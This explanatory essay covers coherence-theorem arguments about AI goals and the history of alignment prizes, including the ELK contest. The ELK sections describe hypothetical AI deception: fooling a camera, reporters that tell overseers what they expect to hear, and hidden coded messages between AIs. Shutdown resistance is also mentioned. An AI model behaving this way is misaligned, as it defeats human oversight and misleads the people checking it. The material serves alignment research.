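In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) traces the second step to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor. Omohundro wrote that he had derived a 1940s theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from "a lack of vulnerabilities", but the theorem contains no mention of vulnerabilities.

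### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached. It has four conditions, or axioms.

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
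- *Independence.* If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers "X with probability *p*, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability *p*, otherwise Z", whatever Z is.
- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it finds some gamble between X and Z better than a certain Y, and another such gamble worse. This rules out an outcome so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it would spoil any gamble.

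Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

An example shows where the utilities come from. Suppose the best outcome is a week in Rome, the worst is staying home, and dinner at a restaurant falls in between. The axioms guarantee that some chance of Rome (otherwise home) is exactly as good to the agent as a guaranteed dinner. If that chance is 30 percent, we can give Rome a utility of 1, home 0 and dinner 0.3. A coin flip between Rome and dinner then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Independence lets us replace the dinner with the 30 percent chance of Rome, so the flip is as good to the agent as a 65 percent chance of Rome. Every other lottery over these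 outcomes reduces to a chance of Rome in the same way, and the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the bigger chance.

None of this explains why an agent should satisfy the axioms in the first place. For that, people turn to money pumps.

### Money pumps

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives an example of how an ordinary person could have circular preferences. You can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, so in each case you prefer less sugar. But you can tell one lump from three, and you have a sweet tooth, so you prefer three. You therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

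Suppose you have the one-lump cup and would pay $1 for any swap you like.

| Swap | Cup you now hold | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | One lump | $0 |
| One lump for three | Three lumps | $1 |
| Three lumps for two | Two lumps | $2 |
| Two lumps for one | One lump | $3 |

You have your original cup back and have lost $3, and the seller can start again.

This simple pump fails against someone who knows what is coming. Textbooks such as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* draw it as a tree of choices, and if you can see the whole tree, you will reason backward from the end. You know you would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave you with one lump again. You prefer three lumps to one, so you stop after the first swap. You have paid $1 for a cup you like better, so you haven't been exploited.

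Gustafsson repairs the pump by having the seller ask for the money first. The seller offers to go away for $1 and leave you with your one-lump cup. If you refuse, the seller offers a free swap for two lumps, then, if you refuse again, a free swap for three. At the last offer, you would take three lumps over one. The middle offer is therefore a choice between two lumps and three, and you would take two. That makes the first offer a choice between two lumps and your own cup minus $1. If you prefer one lump to two by more than a dollar, you pay, even though you could have kept your cup for free by refusing every offer.

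Gustafsson uses such cases to argue that circular preferences are irrational. He doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet such a seller, or that having these preferences usually causes harm. The AI argument requires a different conclusion, that capable machines won't have circular preferences. But a machine that never encounters a money pump may have no reason to change its preferences.

### Yudkowsky's version

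Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the best-known defense of the second step. It starts by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular in textbooks.

Yudkowsky's main example is Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he funds the transplant and turns down the machine, he could move the money, save two more lives and have $900,000 left. If he makes no such mistakes, an observer can find some price per life such that Robert funded every cheaper option that fit his remaining budget and rejected every more expensive one. Robert then acts as if he had put a price on life, even if he finds the idea offensive and has never thought of a number.

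The same reasoning applies to someone who wants several things. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. Economists call her strategy dominated because another available strategy is better in some way she cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky argued that if no consistent exchange rate fits Alice's trades, some rearrangement of them would have left her with more fruit.

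To bring in probability, he adapted a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million (1A) to a 90 percent chance of $5 million (1B). Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million (2B) to a 50 percent chance of $1 million (2A). If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires

$$U(\$1\text{M}) > 0.9\,U(\$5\text{M})$$

and the second requires 0.45 *U*($5M) > 0.5 *U*($1M), which is the same inequality the other way round. No utility function fits both.

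Yudkowsky turned this into a loss of two cents. A switch is set to A, and a coin will be tossed. If it lands heads, you get nothing. If it lands tails, you play 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss you are in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. Now you are choosing between 1A and 1B, so you pay another penny to move the switch back to A.

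His case for applying this to AI is modest. He wrote that even a superintelligence can't compute a perfectly consistent plan, but that people couldn't spot its mistakes, so it would look consistent to us. He added that no rival to expected utility has as many theorems in its favor.

He also admitted that his examples weren't proofs. The real argument, as far as he understood it, was the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he didn't know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. Yet elsewhere in the essay he wrote without qualification that failing to look like an expected utility maximizer "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies".

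### Shah's utility function for any behavior

In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, objected to the third step. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed that any behavior at all maximizes some utility function. Take an agent's policy, which fixes its action *a* after every possible history *h*, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

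The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores less.

A robot that only twitches scores 100 over 100 steps, the highest possible total. Its policy is to keep twitching even if someone comes to unplug it, so *U* gives 1 for twitching and 0 for fighting back. The robot is a perfect expected utility maximizer and is harmless. Even the coffee drinker who pays $3 to go in a circle maximizes a function of this kind, because it gives 1 for each payment.

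What counts as an outcome therefore matters a great deal. If outcomes are cups of coffee and dollars, the drinker has plainly lost something. If an outcome is a whole history, including every action along the way, an observer can always suppose that the drinker wanted to go in circles. Gustafsson deals with this by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This works well for judging people, but a machine might care about a silly difference, and the second and third steps are supposed to hold for machines.

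Shah argued only against the claim that intelligence by itself implies goals. He left open whether people would build AI with goals anyway, and he didn't conclude that advanced AI would be harmless.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepted Shah's argument as technically sound but held that he had missed an important link between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence pushes agents toward goal-directed behavior but does not guarantee it. An agent that cares about several things and keeps removing conflicts between its preferences may become more goal-directed, even if a twitching robot remains possible.

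In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a small case in which the agent's values concern only the final state of the world. If the agent's choices among final states never conflict, there is a ranking of those states for which its policy is the best way to reach highly ranked ones. Shah's trick doesn't work here, because *U* depends on the actions along the way. But the proof assumes that the agent cares only about the final state, which is a large part of what the third step was meant to prove. Wentworth and Lorell also listed features of the toy case that don't generalize.

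The best support for that assumption is that developers often train AI agents by rewarding results, such as writing a program that runs or winning a game. An agent that wasted time going in circles would score badly, and training would tend to remove the habit. This is a decent reason to expect AI that cares about outcomes, but it depends on facts about training that don't follow from the four axioms. Shah himself thinks there are plausible arguments of this sort.

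### Thornley's objection and the missing axiom

Shah had opened his post by endorsing the second step, writing that anyone who deviates from expected utility theory "must be executing a dominated strategy". Five years later Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, checked the theorems that AI safety writers had cited for this claim and found that none proves it.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
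|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent maximizes expected utility if and only if it satisfies the four axioms | Nothing about dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms | Nothing about dominated strategies |
| Dutch book results | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Concerns beliefs and puts no limits on preferences |
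| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Concerns beliefs only |
| Complete class | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Omohundro's derivation had the same gap. According to Thornley, Omohundro ignored Completeness and Continuity, and said his argument was a simpler variant of one in a 1987 paper whose author had assumed every axiom except Independence.

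Completeness can fail even though an agent always has to choose something. In Thornley's example, you can have a Fabergé egg (A) or your long-lost wedding album (B), and you don't prefer either. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it to the album. But you may still have no preference between the egg plus a dollar (A+) and B, even though you certainly prefer A+ to A. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates Completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

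Suppose you start with A+. A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering to swap A+ for B, and then B for A.

| First offer, A+ for B | Second offer, B for A | You end with |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | (none) | A+ |
| Accept | Refuse | B |
| Accept | Accept | A, which is worse than A+ |

Your preferences allow you to accept both swaps and lose a dollar for nothing, but they don't require it. Thornley proposed a rule that prevents the loss: never choose an option you like less than one you turned down earlier. Having given up A+, you refuse A and keep the album. You never preferred A to B, so refusing leaves you no worse off by your own standards.

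The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made you act against your preferences. If you did prefer A to B, then since you also prefer A+ to A, you would prefer A+ to B by transitivity. Both results of accepting the first offer would then be worse than A+, so if you had foreseen the second offer, you would have kept A+. Thornley extended this reasoning to longer series of offers, showing that an agent with foresight and transitive strict preferences can always follow the rule without acting against its preferences.

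Gustafsson had considered a similar escape the year before and rejected it. When the second offer arrives, A+ is no longer available. You have no preference between the remaining options, A and B, and what you gave up earlier is a sunk cost. If only the remaining options may count, nothing is wrong with taking A. Gustafsson agreed that the two-swap scheme is a poor way to make money, because the trader may end up having only swapped the album for the egg and a dollar. He therefore built a longer series of offers that forces an agent with gaps in its preferences to lose, provided that it considers only the options still available at each point.

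Thornley and Gustafsson disagree about whether past options may affect a present choice. For AI, it's hard to see what would rule this out. A programmer could implement Thornley's rule by having the machine keep a list of the options it has turned down. Even if philosophers agreed that consulting the list was irrational, a machine that consulted it would keep its dollar. But Thornley's argument doesn't show that trained AI systems will have preferential gaps or follow his rule. He later used such gaps in a proposal for AI that doesn't resist shutdown.

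Shah replied in the comments with a small theorem. If an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and nobody can profit by leading it through a cycle of switches, then its preferences contain no three-step cycles. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but pointed out that it rules out only cycles and falls far short of proving that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah's setup also assumes completeness, as he had said himself, because the agent has a price for every pair.

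By the end they agreed on the mathematics. Shah accepted that there were no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but found that sense odd. He argued that anyone who puts a theorem into English leaves out some assumptions, and that people had already criticized the assumption that an AI has preferences at all. He's right that earlier critics had come close, but the omission was more than loose wording. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on Arbital, the website for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, describes such theorems as showing, broadly, that an agent without a consistent preference ordering must be executing dominated strategies. The egg owner has no complete ordering, yet avoids dominated strategies by following Thornley's rule.

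### The 2026 argument over Independence

People have tried to drop the Independence axiom as well as Completeness. *On The Independence Axiom*, a widely read LessWrong post from March 2026, compares Independence to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive that postulate from Euclid's others before some of them built consistent geometries without it.

The post starts from a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. He showed that an agent must satisfy Independence if it always carries out its plans and, at each point, considers only what is still possible. Thornley's rule breaks the second condition. An agent that carries out its plans but drops the second condition can violate Independence without losing money. In Yudkowsky's switch game, such an agent pays one penny to move the switch to B and leaves it there after the coin lands tails. The philosopher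 Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. Updateless decision theory similarly has an agent choose a policy and keep to it.

Resolute choice sometimes requires an agent to act against its current preferences. After tails, the resolute agent leaves the switch on B even though it would now prefer the certain million. Thornley's rule avoids this problem, since the egg owner who refuses the second swap isn't going against any preference. Dropping Completeness is therefore easier to defend than dropping Independence.

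The post also claims that an agent can violate Independence safely by predicting its own future choices and planning around them. A variant of the switch game shows that this is wrong. The switch starts on B, and you know that if the coin lands tails, a trickster will offer to move it to A for a penny. You foresee that you would accept, so doing nothing now amounts to holding 2A minus a penny. You prefer 2B, so before the toss you pay the trickster $1 to lock the switch on B. You lose that dollar despite foreseeing everything, since you could have kept B for free by refusing the later offer.

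### Errors that recur

Citing a theorem without its conditions is the most common error in this dispute, and experienced people made it too. Omohundro had been a professor, Shah was doing a doctorate in AI, and Yudkowsky had been writing about decision theory for years. Thornley estimated that the mistake had gone uncorrected for more than a decade, though finding it only required checking what the theorems state.

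Some people make the opposite error and claim to have escaped a theorem whose conditions still hold. *On The Independence Axiom* offers the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of your money to stake on repeated bets, as a strategy that violates Independence. But a Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which is an expected utility, and so satisfies the axiom. Offered a fair coin flip that wins $60 or loses $40, a bettor with $100 compares 160 × 60 = 9,600 with 100 × 100 = 10,000 and refuses. With $1,000, the bettor compares 1,060 × 960 = 1,017,600 with 1,000,000 and accepts. The choice changes with the bettor's wealth, but the utility function stays the same. The post's agent switches to a different function when winnings add up instead of multiplying, but it still satisfies Independence within each kind of game.

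The same post clears up a confusion about the word "utility". In everyday speech it suggests how much someone enjoys or wants a thing, but in the theorem it is a number that an observer works out from choices between gambles. The dinner's utility of 0.3 doesn't mean the diner would enjoy it 30 percent as much as Rome. The diner might enjoy it almost as much but love taking risks. "Rational agents maximize expected utility" therefore doesn't mean they average their feelings across possible futures, and a proof that an AI has a utility function wouldn't show that the AI wants anything in the ordinary sense.

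People can also mistake a description of behavior for the mechanism that produces it, an error Yudkowsky warned against in his own essay. If Robert accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, with no options in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. Neither number has to exist in his head. Likewise, an AI's choices may satisfy all four axioms even if the AI contains no utility function that an engineer could edit to make it safe.

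Finally, an author can choose a utility function or a set of outcomes that already contains the conclusion. Shah did this on purpose, to show how little the theorem rules out. *On The Independence Axiom* comes close to doing it by accident when it defends the usual choices in Allais's puzzle. It argues that getting nothing is worse if you know you could have had a certain million. That may well be true, but it makes "nothing, after refusing a certain million" a separate outcome with its own utility. If that utility is −1, and plain nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, then in Yudkowsky's version of the gambles 1A scores 1 and 1B scores 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.98, while 2A scores 0.5 and 2B scores 0.54. The usual choices, 1A and 2B, then maximize expected utility, so they are not a reason to give up Independence.

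The third step of the coherence argument is often persuasive for the same reason. If an author imagines an AI whose utility is the number of paperclips in the universe, with no upper limit, the AI will unsurprisingly want more resources. A hopeful author can just as easily choose a utility function that includes human welfare and conclude that the AI will be kind. A quick check in either case is to look for another utility function, such as the twitching robot's, that satisfies the same axioms and leads to the opposite behavior.

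## 2017 to 2026: prizes, incubators and mentorship programmes

The claim about coherence theorems lasted for more than a decade partly because nobody was responsible for checking it. From 2017 onward, open contests gave newcomers a judge who had agreed to read their work, which most of them had lacked. Mentorship programs later tried to teach newcomers to find the flaws in their own ideas.

### The AI Alignment Prize

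In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, and Vladimir Slepnev, a longtime LessWrong member, opened a contest for ideas about AI alignment. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, paid for it. Anyone could enter, and a blog post was enough. *Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) reports that the contest drew over 40 entries by the end of December, many more than the three had hoped for, and that they tripled the prize money to $15,000.

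Participation fell after that. The second round drew 37 entries (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), and the third drew submissions from only 12 people (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). The fourth and last round drew 10 entries and closed in January with a final announcement (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019).

| Round | Entries | Awards | Total | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (late 2017) | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Scott Garrabrant, on ways that optimizing for a proxy goes wrong |
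| 2 (early 2018) | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, on sources of misalignment in learning agents |
| 3 (mid-2018) | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | Vanessa Kosoy, for a research agenda based on learning theory |
| 4 (late 2018) | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | Alexander Turner, on limiting an AI's side effects; Garrabrant and Abram Demski, on agents that are part of the world they reason about |

Many of the winners already worked in the field. Four of the six in the first round were at MIRI or at the Foundational Research Institute, another nonprofit. The other two, John Maxwell and Alex Mennen, had no affiliation. The judges wrote that they "aren't fans" of Maxwell's overall proposal but gave him $2,000 because they found the philosophical ideas behind it intriguing.

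Turner was closer to the person the organisers of such a prize might hope to find. When a commenter said that every winner seemed to have been free to work on alignment full time, Turner replied that he had been doing research on molecule design and finishing his coursework. He had developed his third-round entry in his spare time, perhaps five to ten hours a week, thinking about it on walks, in the shower and in dull classes. The core idea had come to him within an hour of reading about the problem. He fixed a serious flaw in it during a flight, after about five hours of work.

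It is hard to say how much of the winning work the prize caused. Garrabrant said his first-round post had sat in his drafts for months, one-fifth written, and he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. Kosoy, who was reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, thought her research agenda would have come out much later or not at all if there had been no prize. But a reader of the second announcement saw no point in rewarding Everitt and Hutter for a 67-page paper they had been writing anyway. Christiano answered that he wanted good alignment work to pay reliably, and that under a rule against rewarding such papers, every winner would have a reason to pretend the prize had made the difference.

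Slepnev also sent feedback to many entrants and kept repeating one message. *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* (Slepnev, 2018) compares alignment to building a bridge across a river. The near bank has materials that people understand, such as mathematics and computer science. The far bank has things like empathy, respect and human values, which would be very useful for building the bridge, but nobody can reach them until it is finished. Too many proposals used them as building blocks anyway. The *H* in the invented formula *M* = *H* × *A* is a black box of this sort.

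A commenter objected that engineers routinely sketch a whole system before they know how each part will work, and that an unspecified part matters only if it is as hard to build as the system itself. The commenter counted splitting an impossible problem into several very hard ones as progress. Slepnev thought fundamental science was a better comparison than software, and suggested telling entrants to "advance the frontier of understanding by one inch" rather than to solve all of alignment at once. Another commenter made a more useful distinction between a component that a designer has good reasons to trust without knowing its details and one that the designer can't reason about at all. A designer who says only that "the AI will contain a model of human preferences" has the second kind, but may have the first after describing how to train that model and arguing why the training should work.

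Slepnev proposed ending the prize because entries were falling and he had no good ideas for reversing the decline. He doubted that anyone would do good work for a chance at $5,000, and thought prestige mattered more but was hard to provide. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists the organizers' time as another constraint. Some entrants gave a different reason. One had felt discouraged by the second round because the winning entries looked so polished. After reading these comments, Slepnev concluded that a competition was probably the wrong way to bring in beginners, who need small, gradual rewards, and that money for studying and mentoring might work better.

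### The guarded vault

Four years later, Christiano tried a contest that set a single problem, whereas the earlier prize had accepted almost any idea about alignment. By then he had founded the Alignment Research Center, which consisted of himself and Mark Xu. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained the problem with a story about a diamond in a vault.

An AI operates the vault's many traps and locks. Its *predictor* takes the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video people would rate highly. Most of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a robber take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, so the AI might choose that sequence.

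The predictor must have somehow represented the trick to forecast the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to add a *reporter*, a second part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The problem, known as ELK, is how to train the reporter to answer honestly even when people can't check the answers.

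Christiano and colleagues worked on this by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder then revises the proposal or drops it.

The builder might begin by training the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people can label every answer correctly. A reporter that learns to answer honestly in these cases may continue to do so in harder ones.

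The breaker replies that two different kinds of reporter would get every one of those questions right. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. People are always right in the easy cases, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers differ only once the AI finds a trick that people can't see. Training may even favor the human simulator, because it copies people's labeling mistakes and so scores better on mislabeled cases.

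Sam Marks, one of the entrants, suggested a revision that penalizes a reporter whose answer changes a lot when the world has changed only a little. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each later attempt. On the tenth, the screen goes up between two camera frames, so nobody watching can tell.

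| | Ninth attempt | Tenth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the screen to go up | 1/256 of a second | 1/512 of a second |
| Does the screen going up appear on the video? | Yes | No |
| Direct translator: is the diamond there? | No | No |
| Human simulator: is the diamond there? | No | Yes |

The two robbery attempts are almost identical, yet the human simulator reverses its answer. Penalizing sudden jumps in the answer should therefore favor the direct translator.

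The breaker can answer this too, because the training process can't measure how much the world has changed and has to measure changes in the predictor's internal state instead. A predictor might store its picture of the world as something like a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers sharply after tiny edits, and would be penalized for it. The builder could try to make the predictor store things more smoothly, but the world itself has sudden jumps. A slightly harder push can send a ball over an edge and leave it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* mentions no version of the idea that escapes this problem. Marks still won $20,000, the largest award of that round according to the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

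Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win without solving the problem if it survived every counterexample on a published list, so that refuting it required a new one. These rules gave newcomers a clear target and a quick verdict, which the AI Alignment Prize had not done.

The standard is also very strict. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* points out that it allows any counterexample, however improbable. Christiano and colleagues assumed in most of their test cases that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, though they expected any real predictor to be much messier. They argued that an honest method ought to work in this simpler case too, and that simple cases let them find mistakes faster. Critics of the method would have preferred to rank proposals by how likely they are to work, since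 an idea that fails only in a far-fetched world might still be the best available.

Holden Karnofsky, who had criticized MIRI in 2012 for having few measurable tests, liked the contest's strict worst-case standard. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), he worried that alignment theorists could easily spend years on "fake progress" because they have no natural way to find out whether an insight matters. A worst-case standard at least rules out ideas quickly. He urged nonspecialists to enter and ask naive questions, but warned that most would spend over half their time trying to understand the rules. The contest existed mainly to help the center find people to hire.

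### What the entrants proposed

By mid-February 2022 the center had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. These awards totaled $274,000, more than four times what the AI Alignment Prize had paid out in all four rounds. Nobody won the $50,000 the center had offered for an especially promising new idea.

The judges were happy with the number and quality of the entries, some of which contained tricks or counterexamples they hadn't seen. But most entries explored approaches the judges had already considered, and about 90 percent fit into a small number of families. The judges admitted that they had underestimated how much the entrants would converge.

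One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary more. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos look the same, while an honest reporter distinguishes a safe diamond from a stolen one even when the videos look the same. But a reporter can also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Proposals of this kind got at most an honorable mention because the center had already listed that counterexample.

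The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Random answers wouldn't help the second AI, so this avoids the guessing problem. The center named sixteen people or teams who proposed some version of the idea, including Karnofsky, who couldn't accept a prize because he was on the center's board.

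The breaker can respond with hidden messages. If a reporter has eight ways to phrase "the diamond is safe", its choice of phrase can carry three bits to the second AI, whether or not the sentence is true. The best entries prevented this by restricting answers to a few fixed options and requiring different answers to agree with one another. The breaker then has to find something that people can't check and that no other answer depends on. In the center's extreme example, a reporter could invent facts about what is happening on the far side of the moon and use them as a code. An entrant could forbid questions about the moon, but the judges thought that any case where tampering is possible leaves similar gaps.

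Another family of proposals involved training a series of reporters alongside a series of gradually stronger predictors. For a very simple predictor, answering honestly might be easiest, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment to stay honest. The judges linked this to the common hope in machine learning that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. Their counterexample was a predictor that acquires a completely new way of modeling the world. Staying honest would then require the reporter to learn a new translation, and simulating a human might be easier.

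These exchanges illustrate the second check, whether the author states the assumptions. Each counterexample exposed something the builder had taken for granted, such as that the predictor stores similar situations in similar ways. The entrants didn't have to be specialists to get this far. *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?* is by a pseudonymous outsider with no experience in AI safety, who wanted to see where 100 hours of thinking about the problem would lead. The writer understood the report in full and was glad to have tried.

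### A theorem about the vault problem

The center had told entrants that better training data probably wouldn't solve ELK, and that they would most likely need to "open up the black box" and reward a reporter for how it reaches its answers as well as for the answers themselves. In 2026, other researchers proved a version of this claim.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI that answers questions about weather reports. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not whether the sun was shining. The developers can check answers about rainfall but not about sunshine, so their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun shone. An honest AI gives its own best guess, while another AI might give the answer it predicts the developers would mark as correct. During training, the two behave identically if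 the developers' marks are always right.

According to the theorem, no training method that relies on feedback and takes account only of an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. Friedl and colleagues stated the result for AI systems that are "robustly capable", meaning that they choose the best available policy however the environment changes.

The theorem's main value is that it turns an informal argument into one with definitions that other people can check. It also gives anyone with a new proposal a quick test, because an idea that consists only of rewarding good answers can't come with a guarantee. The result is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. It doesn't show that training will produce a dishonest AI, or even that it probably will, and it doesn't apply to methods that examine an AI's internal workings.

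The Alignment Research Center's own theoretical work has since taken a different form. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe by analyzing its internal structure, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Testing a model on random inputs would rarely reveal a disaster that happens once in a billion cases. The center has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network directly from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The algorithm's estimates are much easier to check than an argument about vaults, because anyone can run the network many times and compare its average output with the estimate.

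### The AI Alignment Awards

A third contest, the AI Alignment Awards, opened in late 2022 and named its winners in 2023. It offered prizes for progress on two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The other was how to build a capable AI that lets people shut it down. Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who found the gap in the coherence argument, developed part of his later work on shutdown from his entry.

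The organizers would have preferred precise, measurable criteria, but thought that nobody had yet defined the two problems well enough for that. A critic from a university laboratory was worried about the choice of judges. The critic guessed that more than 60 percent of colleagues there, if they saw the list of judges, would conclude that people who knew little about machine learning ran the contest, or that the alignment community looked down on ordinary academic research.

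### Wentworth's impressions

The judges of the vault contest had been surprised that so many entrants thought alike. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, had noticed the same thing while mentoring. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), he used this observation to answer people who wanted to fund nearly everyone. They often compared alignment to venture capital, where an investor backs many start-ups in the hope that a few succeed. That works best if the bets are independent, and Wentworth thought newcomers' ideas were not.

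Wentworth guessed that about 75 percent of newcomers from machine learning first suggest training an AI to help align AI, for example by interpreting another AI's internals, looking for problems in its plans, or helping to design a safe one. People who know less about the field tend to suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear. Those who prefer theory often reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they do. He had started with a variant of that himself.

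He also thought that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful. He thought they could go faster by attacking their own plans, and he recommended the builder and breaker method. That summer he had trained about a dozen people in the MATS program. They argued in teams and changed projects several times. They also spent two days learning to predict what Wentworth would say about an idea, and a third day doing the same for Eliezer Yudkowsky. He estimated that the training saved the median participant roughly three years.

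Wentworth called all of this "highly subjective and tentative personal impressions", and the numbers deserve no more weight than that. He had no comparison group. He was also judging the ideas of people who had just spent two days learning to anticipate his judgment, so part of what looked like three years of progress may have been agreement with him. The claim that newcomers think alike has better support, because the vault contest's judges reached a similar conclusion from 197 written proposals.

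Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at MIRI at the time, replied that training AI to help with alignment wasn't a bad idea. He would tell a newcomer who suggested it that it was an entire research topic and that they still needed a specific idea within it. A commenter named Nicholas Kross had realized that his own "ideas" were really topics after someone at a conference imitated Wentworth's objections for him.

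Radford Neal, a statistician, warned that a mentor might tell a newcomer that an idea won't work and be wrong about the reason. The newcomer may simply move on, even if they might have felt free to question the same objection in a paper. Wentworth answered that this was why he gave his mentees very little feedback on their ideas, and that people should do these exercises with their peers.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought the field had probably suffered on balance from too many people keeping an imaginary Yudkowsky on their shoulder, which pushed them to think in a crude version of his terms. Wentworth said he had designed the exercise to keep his views separate from his mentees' views. When he disagreed with one of them, they would sometimes reply that their imaginary Wentworth had already said so. That shows they could tell his views from their own, but it doesn't settle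 Kulveit's worry, since a person can disagree with someone's conclusions and still borrow all of their concepts.

Another complaint was that critics drop ideas because they might fail, when every idea might fail. Wentworth replied that surprises are certain, so a plan that breaks at the first one will fail. He thought newcomers often call a particular failure unlikely without asking how many other failures it represents. Quintin Pope, also an alignment researcher, disagreed. He thought the field dismissed useful ideas too quickly, and often for the wrong reasons, because people reason badly without experiments.

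### AI help with alignment research in 2026

Hubinger's description has proved more accurate than Wentworth's. By late 2026, AI agents do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, so the most common "bad idea" of 2022 is now routine there. It is still a collection of unsolved research problems, as Hubinger said.

Carlsmith is most hopeful about work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. If AI systems could safely do much of this work, people could use the results to help automate the rest, including conceptual work. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that alignment would keep up with capabilities. A company can tell whether its AI is becoming more capable from a measure as crude as revenue, and can try again after a failure. In alignment, the final judge is a person who may be wrong, and some failures would be permanent. If so, making AI more capable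 may be easier to automate than making it safe. A newcomer who proposes AI assistance today therefore still has to explain who will check its output and how.

### Camps, fellowships and an incubator

After the AI Alignment Prize closed, several commenters agreed that the field was short of mentors. Senior researchers had little time, and teaching took hours away from their research. Kosoy offered about four hours a week to newcomers interested in her agenda, and asked whether she should write a post saying so.

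AI Safety Camp was already organizing small teams of newcomers in 2018. A project leader proposes a topic, and newcomers apply to join a team that works on it for a few months. One commenter on the prize's final announcement thought the camps were a much better use of money than the prize, but gave no figures.

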